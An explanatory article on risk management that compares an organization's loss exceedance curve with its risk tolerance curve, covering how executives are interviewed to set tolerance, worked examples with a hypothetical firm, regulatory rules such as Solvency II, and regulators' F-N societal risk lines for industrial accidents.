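# Comparing an organization's risk tolerance curve with its loss exceedance curve

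## Loss exceedance curves and risk tolerance curves

A loss exceedance curve shows the probability that an organization's losses over a stated period, usually a year, will reach or exceed each amount. A risk tolerance curve, drawn on the same axes, shows the highest probability that the organization's leaders say they will accept for each amount. Wherever the loss exceedance curve is above the risk tolerance curve, the organization carries more risk than its leaders have agreed to. It then has to reduce the risk, pay an insurer to take part of it, or ask the leaders to reconsider their tolerance. Much of the recent writing on the method comes from cybersecurity, but the arithmetic is the same for fires, lawsuits or bridge collapses.

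### The two curves and the test

An organization's yearly loss is the total it loses in one year from the risks it has chosen to study. Nobody knows that total in advance, so an analyst treats it as a probability distribution, a range of possible amounts that each have their own probability. *What Exactly Is a Risk Decision?*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes measuring cyber risk in money, uses the word "risk" to mean this distribution. The exceedance probability of an amount is the chance that the yearly loss will be at least that large. The loss exceedance curve plots this probability on the vertical axis against the amount on the horizontal axis. The curve never rises from left to right, because any year in which a firm loses at least $40 million is also a year in which it loses at least $5 million.

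Reading a point off the curve takes no training. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a curve for an imaginary organization with about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. In his conference talk *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It* (2024), Hubbard, a consultant who teaches the method, reads two points off another curve: about a 40% chance of losing more than $10 million, and about a 10% chance of losing more than $200 million.

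Some practitioners start with a single average, which is simpler. The first model in O'Reilly's *The Rapid Risk Audit*, an extract from a textbook on cybersecurity risk, produces one sum of money. The second uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of imaginary years at random, to produce a distribution of losses. The extra work is useful because, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, explains, the expected loss (each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added up) does not reveal whether the danger lies in many small losses or a few enormous ones.

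Freund (2024), in *From Measurement to Management*, notes that analysts typically annualize cyber losses by multiplying the size of an event by how often it happens. A $300 million loss with a 1% yearly chance becomes $3 million a year. That figure may help with a budget, but it doesn't show whether the firm could survive losing the full $300 million, which is what matters at the far end of the curve.

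Like a loss exceedance curve, a risk tolerance curve pairs loss amounts with probabilities. Executives cannot guarantee that they will never lose more than $100 million, because some small chance always remains. *A conversation about risk should start with a question about tolerance* (2021), from the insurance broker WTW, recommends attaching a probability to the amount, such as 2% for losses above $100 million. That pair is one point on the risk tolerance curve, and a few more, usually from interviews with executives, give the rest of it.

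Write EP(x) for the exceedance probability of a loss x, and T(x) for the probability that the leaders accept. The organization passes if

EP(x) ≤ T(x) for every loss x.

For an organization's risk to be within its tolerance, its loss exceedance curve must lie at or below its risk tolerance curve at every loss amount. A margin at one amount does not make up for an excess at another.

Mullins's software model in *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation*, translated from one by Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, has two loss exceedance curves. The inherent curve describes the organization with no protective measures, and the residual curve describes it with those measures in place. The residual curve is the one that has to pass the test. The gap between the two curves shows how much the measures reduce risk.

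### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Practitioners often confuse risk tolerance with risk appetite and risk capacity. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes risk appetite as the types and amount of risk, on a broad level, that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of the organization's mission. Risk tolerance is the specific level of risk that is acceptable within that appetite, stated in terms that staff can measure. In one example, a global retailer's appetite statement is that disruptions to customer-facing websites must be minimal. Its tolerance statement is that regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers.

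The retailer's tolerance limits the size of an outage but not how often one may happen, whereas a risk tolerance curve limits both. The curve also fits the glossary of the first NIST guide, which defines tolerance as readiness to bear residual risk, the risk that remains after the organization has responded.

Risk capacity is how much risk an organization can bear, regardless of how much its leaders want to take. The standard definition, from finance, appears in the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which was written for large banks and their supervisors. It defines risk capacity as the maximum risk an institution can take on with its current resources before it breaches its constraints, including capital and liquidity rules and obligations to depositors and shareholders. Risk appetite must stay within capacity. A bank reaches its capacity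 well before it has lost everything, because its regulators would step in first.

"Risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" have no settled definitions. The FSB notes in a footnote that authors use "appetite", "tolerance" and "limits" with slightly different meanings, and it does not use the word "tolerance" elsewhere. NC State's *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* summarizes guidance from COSO, whose risk framework many companies follow, and defines tolerance as the deviation from its goals that an organization will accept. *Risk Appetite*, from the British risk managers' association Airmic, defines tolerance as the specific maximum that an organization will take of each relevant risk. Hubbard titles a slide "A Version of Risk Tolerance" but labels the line on it "Risk Appetite".

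A risk tolerance curve is closest to Airmic's sense of risk tolerance because it sets an upper limit, whereas a deviation from a target would be a range above and below that target. However, the curve usually applies to the organization's total loss, while Airmic sets a maximum for each risk separately.

### A firm with three risks

A hypothetical firm has $200 million of equity, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by that amount. In any year it has a 20% chance of losing $5 million to a system outage, a 5% chance of losing $40 million to a theft of customer data, and a 1% chance of losing $300 million to a disaster at its main plant. Each event happens at most once a year and always causes the same loss. The events are independent, so one happening does not change the chance of the others. Analysts simulate real losses because they vary in size, but with fixed losses the calculation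 can be done by hand.

The firm loses at least $5 million if any of the three events happens. The chance that none happens is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.7524, so the chance of losing at least $5 million is 24.76%, or 24.8% after rounding. The firm loses at least $40 million if it suffers the theft or the disaster, and the chance of that is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%. The outage and the theft together cost only $45 million, so a loss of at least $200 million requires the disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening.

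The firm's executives accept a 30% annual chance of losing at least $5 million, an 8% chance of losing at least $40 million and a 0.5% chance of losing at least $200 million. They chose $200 million because losing that much would use up all the firm's equity and leave it insolvent.

| Yearly loss of at least | Firm's probability | Executives accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 24.8% | 30% | passes |
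| $40 million | 5.95% | 8% | passes |
| $200 million | 1% | 0.5% | fails |

The firm's risk is within tolerance at the first two points, but in the tail, the far right of the graph, it is double what the executives accept. The average loss does not show this. It is $6 million a year, made up of $1 million from the outage, $2 million from the theft and $3 million from the disaster. A firm whose only risk was a 60% chance each year of losing $10 million would have the same average, but no single year could ruin it.

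The firm's full curve is a staircase. It is at 24.8% for losses up to $5 million, 5.95% from there to $40 million, and 1.99% from there to $45 million. A loss in that last range can come from either the disaster or the outage and the theft in the same year. From $45 million to $300 million, the curve is flat at 1%. Losses above $300 million require the disaster and at least one of the other events. The last step is at $345 million, the loss if all three events happen in the same year, which has a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

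Assuming independence hardly affects the result in this example, though it is a strong assumption that analysts often get wrong. The chance of losing at least $5 million would be 26% if the three events never coincided and 20% if they overlapped as much as possible. For a loss of at least $40 million, the chances would be 6% and 5%. Either way, the firm would stay within its risk tolerance at those two points, and the chance of losing at least $200 million would still be 1%.

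### Getting back under the line

In the first of the two guides, Quinn and colleagues list four responses to a risk. An organization can accept a risk that is within tolerance, avoid it by giving up the activity, mitigate it by making it less likely or less damaging, or transfer part of the cost to somebody else. The firm's natural choices are to mitigate or transfer, but either way it has to spend the money on the risk that puts it over its tolerance at $200 million. Removing the outage and the theft would halve the average loss to $3 million, but the firm would still exceed its tolerance at $200 million by the same margin.

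Halving the chance of the disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, does bring the firm within its tolerance. The probabilities at the three points become 24.4%, 5.48% and 0.5%, and the firm passes because its loss exceedance curve may touch the tolerance curve as long as it does not rise above it. The firm has no margin, though, and would still fail if the true chance were 0.6%. Its analysts cannot observe that chance directly, because an event this rare may never have happened to the firm.

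Insurance reduces what the firm pays for the disaster but not the chance that it happens. It keeps the firm from failing only if the policy's limit is high enough. Freund describes a company whose cover starts at $5 million and stops at about $50 million, so the insurer pays at most $45 million. With the same policy, this firm would still bear $255 million of the disaster and would fail. If the insurer paid a little over $100 million, the firm's share would fall below $200 million. The firm could then lose $200 million only if the outage or the theft happened in the same year as the disaster. The chance of that is at most 0.24%, well below the 0.5% that the executives accept.

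That calculation uses only the three points the executives gave, but the test applies at every loss. Suppose the firm joins its points with straight lines on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. Hubbard's graph uses this kind of scale for losses. The accepted probability then falls from 8% at $40 million to 0.5% at $200 million, passing through 1% at about $134 million. If the firm kept $190 million of the disaster, it would fail the test, because it would have a 1% chance of losing $190 million, where the line is close to 0.5%. To pass everywhere, it must keep no more than about $134 million and insure the other $166 million. The amount of insurance the firm needs therefore depends heavily on how it draws the line between the points the executives gave.

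The graph leaves out the insurance premium, which the firm pays every year whether or not a disaster occurs. It also leaves out harm that stays with the firm whatever the policy covers. Quinn and colleagues give the loss of customers' trust as an example.

The firm could also keep its risks and raise its risk tolerance curve. Freund argues that if an organization will not pay for the controls needed to bring it within its stated appetite, it chose the wrong threshold and should choose another. There is some sense in this, since a limit does little to reduce risk if nobody will fund the controls to meet it. But a firm that raises its curve whenever compliance looks expensive will always be within its tolerance, however much risk it carries.

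An F-N curve is the same graph with deaths in place of money. It plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. *Risk Analysis Results*, a US Army Corps of Engineers guide to risk software, uses "loss exceedance" and "F-N" as names for the same plot. Frequency and probability are nearly equal when both are small. For example, an accident that happens at random 0.01 times a year on average has a 0.995% chance of happening at least once in a given year.

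This arithmetic takes the 30%, the 8% and the 0.5% as given. People who manage large risks disagree about how to set such numbers and about whether to draw a line at all. Many risk consultants think the firm's executives should set them, and can do so if asked the right questions. Some safety regulators draw the line themselves, in deaths, on behalf of the people who could be killed. Some decision analysts would drop the line and have the firm choose the option with the least expected disutility, which is the probability-weighted average of how bad each outcome would be. Developers of advanced AI have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model triggers safeguards or a halt.

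## Asking executives to state the firm's tolerance

Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, who wrote a textbook on cybersecurity risk together, think executives can state a risk tolerance curve in one meeting of about 90 minutes. The executives don't need to know statistics. An analyst names a loss and a probability, asks whether they would accept that risk, and changes the probability until their answer changes. Repeating this for three or four losses gives enough points to draw a curve.

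Analysts also interview people to build the loss exceedance curve, but those interviews collect estimates. In *How To Do Rapid Risk Interviews*, Seiersen (2025) has the analyst ask senior managers for a low, a middle and a high figure, where the high one should be surprising but not shocking. One client estimated that it stored between 5 million and 50 million records, with 35 million in the middle. Someone could check that estimate by counting the records, but there is no similar check on whether an 8% chance of losing $40 million is acceptable, so the answer depends a lot on who is in the room and how the analyst puts the question.

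### Who answers, and about what

Hubbard and Seiersen interview managers who are senior enough to state, as policy, how much risk the organization will accept. The cyber insurer Resilience, where Seiersen is chief risk officer, wants the finance and security chiefs to define the tolerance together. Finance controls the insurance and cash reserves, security controls the safeguards, and the two often work in isolation.

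A working party of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, studied the problem in 2005. Its paper, *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences* (Ruhm, Atkins and colleagues), recommends interviewing each executive separately and then reconciling the answers in a group, partly because personal circumstances affect the answers. A manager close to retirement may be very cautious about the next year or two but relaxed about hazards that will take longer to appear. A new chief executive, brought in to fix things, may drop every risk the old team took or take risks that it avoided.

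The working party also wants the executives to agree on what "risk" means before they discuss numbers. They might start with a sentence such as "We want the probability of insolvency to be acceptably small" and only then decide how small. Ruhm and colleagues point out that property insurance actuaries tend to think about the final cost of a block of policies, which may take decades to emerge, while many other actuaries look at the balance sheet over a year. Two people with those habits could agree on a 1% probability but have different time periods in mind.

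The analyst therefore has to set the period first. In its sample question, Resilience asks whether the company is comfortable with a 34% chance of losing $20 million or more over three years. If every year carried the same independent chance, and the whole loss fell in one year, that would be about 13% a year. An executive who mistook the 34% for an annual chance would be judging a risk more than two and a half times as high as the actual annual risk.

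The probability must also include the chance that the event happens at all. *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, published by ISACA, an association of IT governance professionals, has a chart with a tolerance line. In its example, there is a 60% probability that losses will exceed $20 million *if* a ransomware attack occurs. If the attack had a 10% chance of happening in a given year, the yearly probability of losing more than $20 million would be 6%, which is the number to compare with a yearly tolerance.

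### The questions

Many boards begin by refusing to accept any loss. In an interview with KBI.Media, Seiersen describes boards and risk committees that tell their security chief they have zero risk tolerance. GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals, thinks zero tolerance can be right for some risks, such as the death of a worker at a large bank. That is easy to agree with as a statement of values, but it can't work as a point on a tolerance curve, since no bank can reduce the probability of a worker's death to zero.

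An analyst might interview the chief executive and the finance chief of the firm with $200 million of equity, which earns about $30 million a year. The two executives have agreed that "loss" means the firm's total loss in one year from all the risks it studies, after insurance has paid. The analyst asks whether they would accept a 10% chance of losing $5 million or more next year.

"I'd rather not accept any chance," says the chief executive. The analyst replies that the firm accepts some chance every day it stays open, since it could always spend more on safeguards. The chief executive then agrees to 10% and to 20%, but refuses 40%. "That's two years in every five," she says. "The board would want to know what we were doing." She accepts 30% and turns down 35%, so the analyst writes down 30%.

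The next loss they consider is $40 million, which is more than a year's profit. The finance chief says it would also break the terms of the firm's bank loan. Neither of them will accept a 10% chance of it. Both accept 5% without much thought, and they reluctantly settle on 8%.

For the last point on the curve, the analyst asks what size of loss would make the firm insolvent. The finance chief says 200 million, because beyond that the firm would owe more than it owns. The analyst suggests tolerating a 1% chance per year of a loss at least that large. The chief executive asks what that would mean over the ten years she hopes to stay, and refuses when she learns it is nearly one chance in ten. She would happily accept 0.1%, but the finance chief doubts that the firm could pay for the safeguards. They agree on 0.5% per year, which is about a 5% chance over ten years.

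A yes shows only that the leaders' limit is at least as high as the chance they accepted, so the analyst needs to keep asking until she has a yes and a no close together. If she had stopped at the first yes, which was 10% for the $5 million loss, the firm's actual chance of 24.8% would have appeared to exceed its tolerance, even though its leaders accept that risk.

Some executives object that the risk they would accept depends on what it costs to avoid. Hubbard and Seiersen consider this reasonable, and suggest collecting separate answers for different levels of spending if the executives have time. But in their experience, most leaders will agree that there is a maximum risk they would accept, whatever it costs to avoid. Decision analysts who would replace the curve with a utility function that has a single risk tolerance coefficient take the objection much more seriously.

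### Joining the points

The interview produces three points on the tolerance curve. In Hubbard and Seiersen's method, the analyst interpolates between them and gives the finished curve to the executive for approval. The executive should check it carefully, because equally natural ways of drawing the line between the points give very different limits.

The firm has no stated tolerance at $100 million, for example. If the analyst joins the 8% and the 0.5% with a straight line on ordinary axes, the firm may run a 5.2% chance of losing that much. The limit is 3.7% if only the loss axis is logarithmic, and about 1.7% if both axes are. Logarithmic axes suit losses and probabilities that range over several orders of magnitude, and they are the more cautious choice here. But the executives stated none of these limits, so the obvious remedy is to ask them a fourth question, about $100 million.

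The curve also needs a rule for losses beyond the last point. The firm could meet its limit of a 0.5% chance of losing $200 million or more by halving the chance of its plant disaster, which would cost $300 million. If the line stays flat at 0.5% beyond $200 million, the firm passes. If the line keeps falling at the same rate, the firm may run only about a 0.25% chance of losing $300 million or more, so it fails. The choice of rule might matter to the firm's creditors and neighbors, even if an executive sees little point in it because the firm is insolvent either way.

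After that, the curve goes to the board. NACD, the US association of corporate directors, reports that participants in one of its councils agreed that boards should review the main quantitative and qualitative risks and discuss the company's tolerance for each. GARP advises firms to plan in advance how they will return to a tolerable level if a risk exceeds its threshold. Without such a plan, the first breach is likely to start an argument about whether the curve was right. WTW recommends repeating the exercise at least every other year, because a takeover, new shareholders or a new regulation can change what a company is able or willing to bear.

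### One curve or several

The example firm has one curve for its total loss. It could instead have a curve for each risk, which would be easier to delegate because the head of IT can act on a limit on outages but can do little about a limit on total loss.

However, people who consider risks one at a time tend to underestimate the total. Ruhm and colleagues illustrate this with a bag of marbles, of which 10% are red. If someone draws a marble seven times, putting it back each time, the chance of drawing at least one red marble is 52%. Most people guess much closer to 10%, because they start from the chance on a single draw and adjust too little. Ruhm and colleagues suggest that executives could make the same error when judging risk. A board that accepts a 2% annual chance of a major loss from each of twenty independent risks has accepted a 33% annual chance of at least one such loss, perhaps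 without noticing.

In WTW's approach, the company sets a tolerance for the whole group, then divides it among subsidiaries, departments and individual risks. The shares can add up to more than the group's tolerance if the risks rarely go wrong together, but they may have to add up to less if one cause can set off several losses. WTW's clients usually give 20% of the tolerance to insurable risks, so a limit of $100 million at 2% for the company becomes $20 million at 2% for those risks.

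Dividing a company's loss limit among its divisions without lowering the probability controls the company's total risk less well than it appears to. Suppose executives accept a 2% chance of losing at least $100 million, so the company allows each of its five divisions a 2% chance of losing at least $20 million. If each division has an independent 2% chance of losing $100 million, every division is within its limit, but the company's chance of losing at least $100 million is 9.6%, almost five times what the executives accepted.

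The company could instead divide the probability, allowing each division a 0.4% chance of losing $100 million. The chance that at least one division loses that much then can't exceed 2%, whether or not the losses are independent. But moderate losses in several divisions could still add up to $100 million, so the firm could exceed its tolerance even if every division stays within its limit. A firm is therefore better off stating its tolerance for the total loss, deriving the managers' limits from it, and checking them by simulating all the risks together.

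### Whether to show the current curve first

Executives find questions about tolerance abstract. One way to make them concrete is to start with the risk the firm already carries. Resilience gives its hypothetical company a 34% chance of losing at least $20 million over three years and a 20% chance of losing at least $100 million, then asks what the company would pay each year to reduce those chances to 10% and 5%. This puts the cost into the question and keeps leaders from choosing a curve so strict that they could never afford to meet it.

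Freund uses a table of possible loss thresholds. For a company with revenue of $4.49 billion, the thresholds are shares of that revenue, starting at 0.01%, or $449,000. Next to each threshold is the probability of losing that much, read from the company's current loss exceedance curve. The stakeholders look for a threshold they can all accept, and Freund says their choice will rest largely on an emotional response.

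The danger is anchoring, which means starting from whatever number is at hand and not moving far enough from it. Freund's table encourages this. In his example, the company has about a 6.25% chance of losing more than $50 million. If its leaders chose $50 million as a limit and accepted the 6.25% printed beside it, their tolerance at that point would equal their current risk. The firm would pass the test by definition, as it would if the figure were 12%. Freund avoids this by comparing a $5 million threshold with the average loss, which is $8.56 million in the example. But an average doesn't show how likely losses of different sizes are, and a tolerance curve is meant to use that information.

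Neither Freund nor Resilience compares executives who saw the current curve with executives who didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even with the curve hidden, the analyst's opening 10% is still an anchor. Ruhm and colleagues suggest asking about the same preference in several ways and judging the answers as a group, because people often choose differently when only the wording changes. An analyst could also start at 1% with one executive and 50% with another, and see whether they give the same final answer.

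I think it is best to ask executives for their tolerance first, then show them the curve, and then let them change their answers, keeping a record of both sets. Most vendors use a different order.

The executives' first answers are closer to what they want, while their second answers are closer to what they will pay for. A large gap between the two is worth a board's attention.

### Tying the points to money the firm can count

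A $40 million loss is hard to judge without knowing its effect on the firm. WTW suggests translating each loss into the figures that finance staff already follow. For example, if a $100 million loss would cut earnings per share by 5%, would shareholders accept it, and would it break a promise to lenders? WTW also considers how long the chief executive expects to stay. One who expects to stay five years may tolerate one such year, which corresponds to a probability of about 20% a year. In a case study in WTW's *Risk Tolerance Clarified* (2023), a company's risk and treasury staff set their thresholds this way, using earnings per share and the ratio of net debt to earnings.

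A firm's risk tolerance depends partly on its resilience, meaning how much cash it has to absorb a loss. A loss that would ruin a small company may hardly affect one with billions in reserve. The example firm's executives based their first point on how often the board would tolerate a loss of that size, their second on a year's profit and the terms of a loan, and their third on the firm's equity.

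Insurance records are partial evidence of a firm's risk tolerance, since they show what it has actually done. The level at which cover starts shows roughly how much the firm is prepared to pay itself, but the level at which cover stops may only reflect what insurers would sell or what the budget allowed. Seiersen goes further, calling a loss that a company reports to its insurer an "empirical, mathematically unambiguous, and contractually binding" example of its risk tolerance. But Seiersen's own guide describes a company with one of the largest stores of regulated personal data in the cloud, whose insurance was far too small for the risk. The company doubled its limits after a few days of interviews, so the old limit was not a true measure of its tolerance.

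For insurers in the European Union, the law sets one point on the tolerance curve. The rule is part of Solvency II (*Directive 2009/138/EC*, 2009). *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, defines the required capital as the Value-at-Risk of an insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Own funds are roughly the insurer's assets minus what it owes, and Value-at-Risk at 99.5% is the loss it has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding. An insurer that holds exactly the required capital therefore has a one in 200 chance of losing all of it within a year.

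On a tolerance curve, this is the single point at which the loss equals the insurer's own funds and the accepted probability is 0.5%. The example firm, with $200 million of equity, chose the same point. WTW doubts that most companies outside insurance would want to hold that much capital.

The 99.5% rule has no effect on the rest of the curve. Two insurers might each have €200 million of own funds and a 0.4% chance of a disaster that would wipe those funds out. One would lose €210 million in its disaster and the other €2 billion. Both meet the requirement, though the second would leave its policyholders with far larger unpaid claims. The rule also doesn't limit how often an insurer may lose €50 million.

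An insurer can also meet the rule by raising capital without changing its risks. If the example firm raised its equity to $310 million, only the plant disaster and the data theft in the same year would exhaust it. The chance of that is 0.05%, so the firm would comfortably meet the 99.5% standard. But it would still have a 1% chance of losing $200 million, twice the chance its executives accepted. An analyst should ask them at the time whether they had meant $200 million or "all our equity".

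Credit ratings can supply further points on the tolerance curve. S&P Global's earlier capital criteria for insurers used four confidence levels, from 97.2% to 99.9%, which correspond to accepted probabilities from 2.8% down to 0.1%. It later moved to higher levels. According to *S&P Rating Criteria Prompts Reinsurance Rethink*, by the reinsurance broker Gallagher, the natural catastrophe test is now a one-in-333-year event (0.3% a year) for an AA rating and a one-in-500-year event for AAA, where the previous model started from one in 250. An insurer that wants to keep its AA rating has to take the 0.3% as given, and may have to revise it when S&P does.

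### Other ways of asking

Ruhm and colleagues describe several alternatives to the yes-or-no interview, including the Delphi method, which brings separate answers together. Participants answer a few simple questions, then further questions based on the responses, until nobody has anything new to propose. They then rank the proposals and see the combined scores. If the chief executive had said 0.2% for insolvency and the finance chief 1%, a round or two would at least bring out their reasons. Ruhm and colleagues warn that whoever runs the process can also use it to push through a decision already made.

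Conjoint analysis comes from market research. The researcher offers buyers pairs of products that differ in several features and infers from their choices how much they care about each feature. The working party illustrates this with a hypothetical survey of 54 choices between cars that differ in seats, mileage and price. The analyst scores each level of a feature by counting how often the buyer picks it and subtracting the lowest count for that feature. For a family of four, six seats instead of two is worth 19 points, paying $15,000 instead of $35,000 is worth 16, and mileage hardly matters. For a recent graduate, the lower price is worth 24 points and extra seats are worth nothing.

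A firm could apply the same method to insurance. Its executives might choose between a cheap policy that leaves the firm to cover $134 million of the losses from a plant disaster and a more expensive one that leaves it to cover $50 million. This choice includes the price of safety, which the interview mostly leaves out. But an analyst would need further assumptions to turn such trade-offs into a maximum acceptable probability for each loss.

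The working party also describes quality function deployment, a method from manufacturing that scores each option on several criteria, weights the scores and adds them up. The method is easy to get wrong. In the worked example, both buyers want high mileage, but the cars with the lowest mileage receive the top score. Correcting this changes the family's best car from a four-seater to a tie between two six-seaters. Hubbard would have a more basic objection, since he cites research concluding that risk matrices, which also rely on scores, are unfit for any important decision.

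### The case for asking

The best argument for interviewing executives is that a firm has a risk tolerance even if nobody states it. Every budget and insurance policy leaves some chance of each loss, and leaders accept that chance when they approve them, even if they dislike being asked for a number. Ruhm and colleagues observe that such preferences are implicit in nearly all decisions and generally unknown to the people who make them. As a result, one department may spend heavily to avoid a risk that another accepts without considering it.

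Once executives write down their tolerance as a number, other people can challenge it. A director can ask why the chance of insolvency should be 0.5% and not 0.1%, and what the difference would cost. That discussion is hard to have about a risk labeled "high". As Hubbard writes on a slide, "Unambiguous risk lets us have unambiguous risk tolerance." The label "high" also leaves open what the firm should do. If the firm has a 1% chance of losing $200 million and its limit is 0.5%, it must reduce the risk, insure it or openly change the limit.

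CISO Series, a newsletter for security chiefs, reports that critics see quantitative risk management as theater that makes boards comfortable. Sam Liles, interim security chief at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, argues there that the numbers become a crutch and that organizations stop doing the hard work of deciding what loss is unacceptable. This is a fair criticism of a loss exceedance curve on its own, but it is much weaker against the tolerance interview, which asks executives to decide what loss is unacceptable.

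The evidence for this method is weak. Hubbard and Seiersen say that they have collected tolerance curves from many organizations, and that senior managers understood the questions even where staff had predicted they wouldn't. Hubbard sells consulting, Seiersen works for an insurer, Freund works for Kovrr, which sells cyber risk products, and WTW is a broker. They have seen more of these meetings than most academics, but all of them gain when companies adopt the method. Hubbard and Seiersen themselves insist that testimonials prove nothing about a risk method, and Hubbard warns of an "analysis placebo", in which people grow more confident in their decisions without making better ones. By that standard, an executive's satisfaction is not evidence that the interview worked. A better test would be to ask the same executives again some months later, with different opening numbers, and see whether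 they gave the same curve.

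## Societal risk lines set by regulators

The example firm's executives accept a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $200 million or more. If every disaster of that size also killed 50 people living near the plant, their limit would allow one such disaster every 200 years. Britain's safety regulator considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The executives would accept such disasters at 25 times the regulator's maximum rate.

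The executives may not have considered deaths outside the firm, since the analyst asked them only about the firm's money. Safety regulators in several countries think that when an accident could kill people outside the firm, a public authority should set the limit and express it in deaths. The neighbors take no part in the interview and may gain nothing from the plant. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy statement from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the main argument, which is that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Weighing costs against benefits cannot guarantee that protection, because a large enough benefit would justify any risk.

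Regulators call the danger of many people dying in one accident societal risk, and some limit it with a line on an F-N graph. A limit on the risk to each person does not account for how many people one accident could kill. HSE, for example, considers a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 the most that a member of the public should bear from an activity that serves the wider interest of society. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a paper on the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, explains that a plant beside one farmhouse and a plant beside a town could both meet that limit. Only the plant beside the town could kill hundreds of people at once.

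### Building an F-N curve

To build an F-N curve, an analyst lists possible accidents and estimates how often each could happen and how many people it would kill. A gas leak can kill nobody or hundreds depending on the wind, so the analyst splits it into several scenarios.

Suppose the example firm's plant stores chlorine. Most of the disasters behind its 1% yearly figure are fires that would wreck the buildings without killing anyone outside the fence, but three kinds of accident could kill neighbors. Per million years of operation, the analyst expects 300 loading bay fires that would each kill two people, 50 broken pipes that would each kill ten, and 40 burst storage tanks. In 70% of the tank bursts, the wind would carry the gas over an industrial estate, where it would kill 50 people. In 5%, the wind would carry it over a housing estate, where it would kill 200. In the rest, the gas would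 blow out to sea.

| Scenario | Deaths (N) | Frequency per million years | Frequency of N or more deaths (F), per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts, gas reaches housing | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Tank bursts, gas reaches industrial estate | 50 | 28 | 30 |
| Pipe breaks | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Loading bay fire | 2 | 300 | 380 |

The analyst lists the scenarios from most to least deadly and adds up the frequencies going down the table, so the frequency of 50 or more deaths is 2 + 28 = 30 per million years. The F-N curve plots the last column against the number of deaths, usually on logarithmic axes, and falls in steps like the firm's loss exceedance curve.

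A frequency of 30 per million years is a 0.003% chance in any one year. The firm's loss exceedance curve shows a 1% chance of losing more than $300 million, so these accidents would be too rare to notice on it. The F-N curve also counts each accident separately. Five accidents in one year that killed ten people each would not count as a 50-death event, whereas five losses of $10 million would add up to $50 million on the firm's curve.

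The frequencies are the weakest part of the calculation, because no plant has run long enough to show how often its rarest accidents happen. Analysts usually borrow failure rates from many similar plants. In *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, a paper on Britain's work in this area, O'Donnell (2009) explains that an operator should use data from its own site as far as it can, and may aim for a best estimate. A regulator advising on building near the plant uses typical industry data and leans toward caution. The same plant can therefore have two different but defensible F-N curves.

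### The parts of a criterion line

A criterion line sets the highest frequency, F, that a regulator will tolerate for accidents that kill at least N people. Its usual formula is F = C/N^a. In TU Delft's engineering textbook chapter *Safety Standards*, the base point C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the slope a determines how fast the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. With a slope of 1, which the chapter calls risk neutral, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, which it calls risk averse, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer.

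Some lines also have cut-offs. A vertical cut-off marks a number of deaths beyond which the regulator will accept no accident, or only an extremely rare one. A horizontal cut-off marks a frequency below which the regulator disregards accidents.

The Dutch line for chemical sites was 10^-3/N^2, which has a base point of one in 1,000 years for one death and a slope of 2. Hong Kong's upper line has the same base point but a slope of 1. To prevent disasters that kill more than 1,000 people, the Hong Kong Planning Department adds a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, which runs down to a frequency of one in a billion years. The US Army Corps of Engineers' line for existing dams has the same base point and slope as Hong Kong's upper line.

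The UK has published a point instead of a line. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, turned the point into a line by assuming a slope of 1. (COMAH is the UK's set of regulations on major accident hazards.)

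| Deaths in one accident | Example plant | UK point, extended with slope 1 | Hong Kong upper line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 80 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 or more | 30 | 200 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 200 or more | 2 | 50 | 5 | 0.025 |

Frequencies in the table are per million years. The plant is well within the UK limit. It meets Hong Kong's limit at 10 and 200 deaths but exceeds it at 50, so it fails that limit overall. It exceeds the Dutch line throughout, by a factor of 8 at 10 deaths and a factor of 75 at 50 deaths.

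### Between the lines

Many regulators also draw a lower line. Between the two lines is the ALARP region, where a firm must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's withdrawn guidance put the lower line 100 times below the upper one. At 50 deaths, the ALARP region in the UK would then run from 2 to 200 accidents per million years, and the example plant is inside it at 30. Lewis warns that people often assume a risk in this region is already ALARP. It is ALARP only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

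Suppose the firm could replace its tank with one that never bursts. That would prevent the accidents that kill 50 and 200 people, which account for 0.0018 expected deaths a year, or 0.054 over 30 years. HSE's guidance valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the new tank would be worth about £89,000. The firm could not refuse just because the tank cost more than that. The guidance mentioned a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit, with the multiple rising as the risk approaches intolerable. A firm near the intolerable limit might have to pay up to about £890,000.

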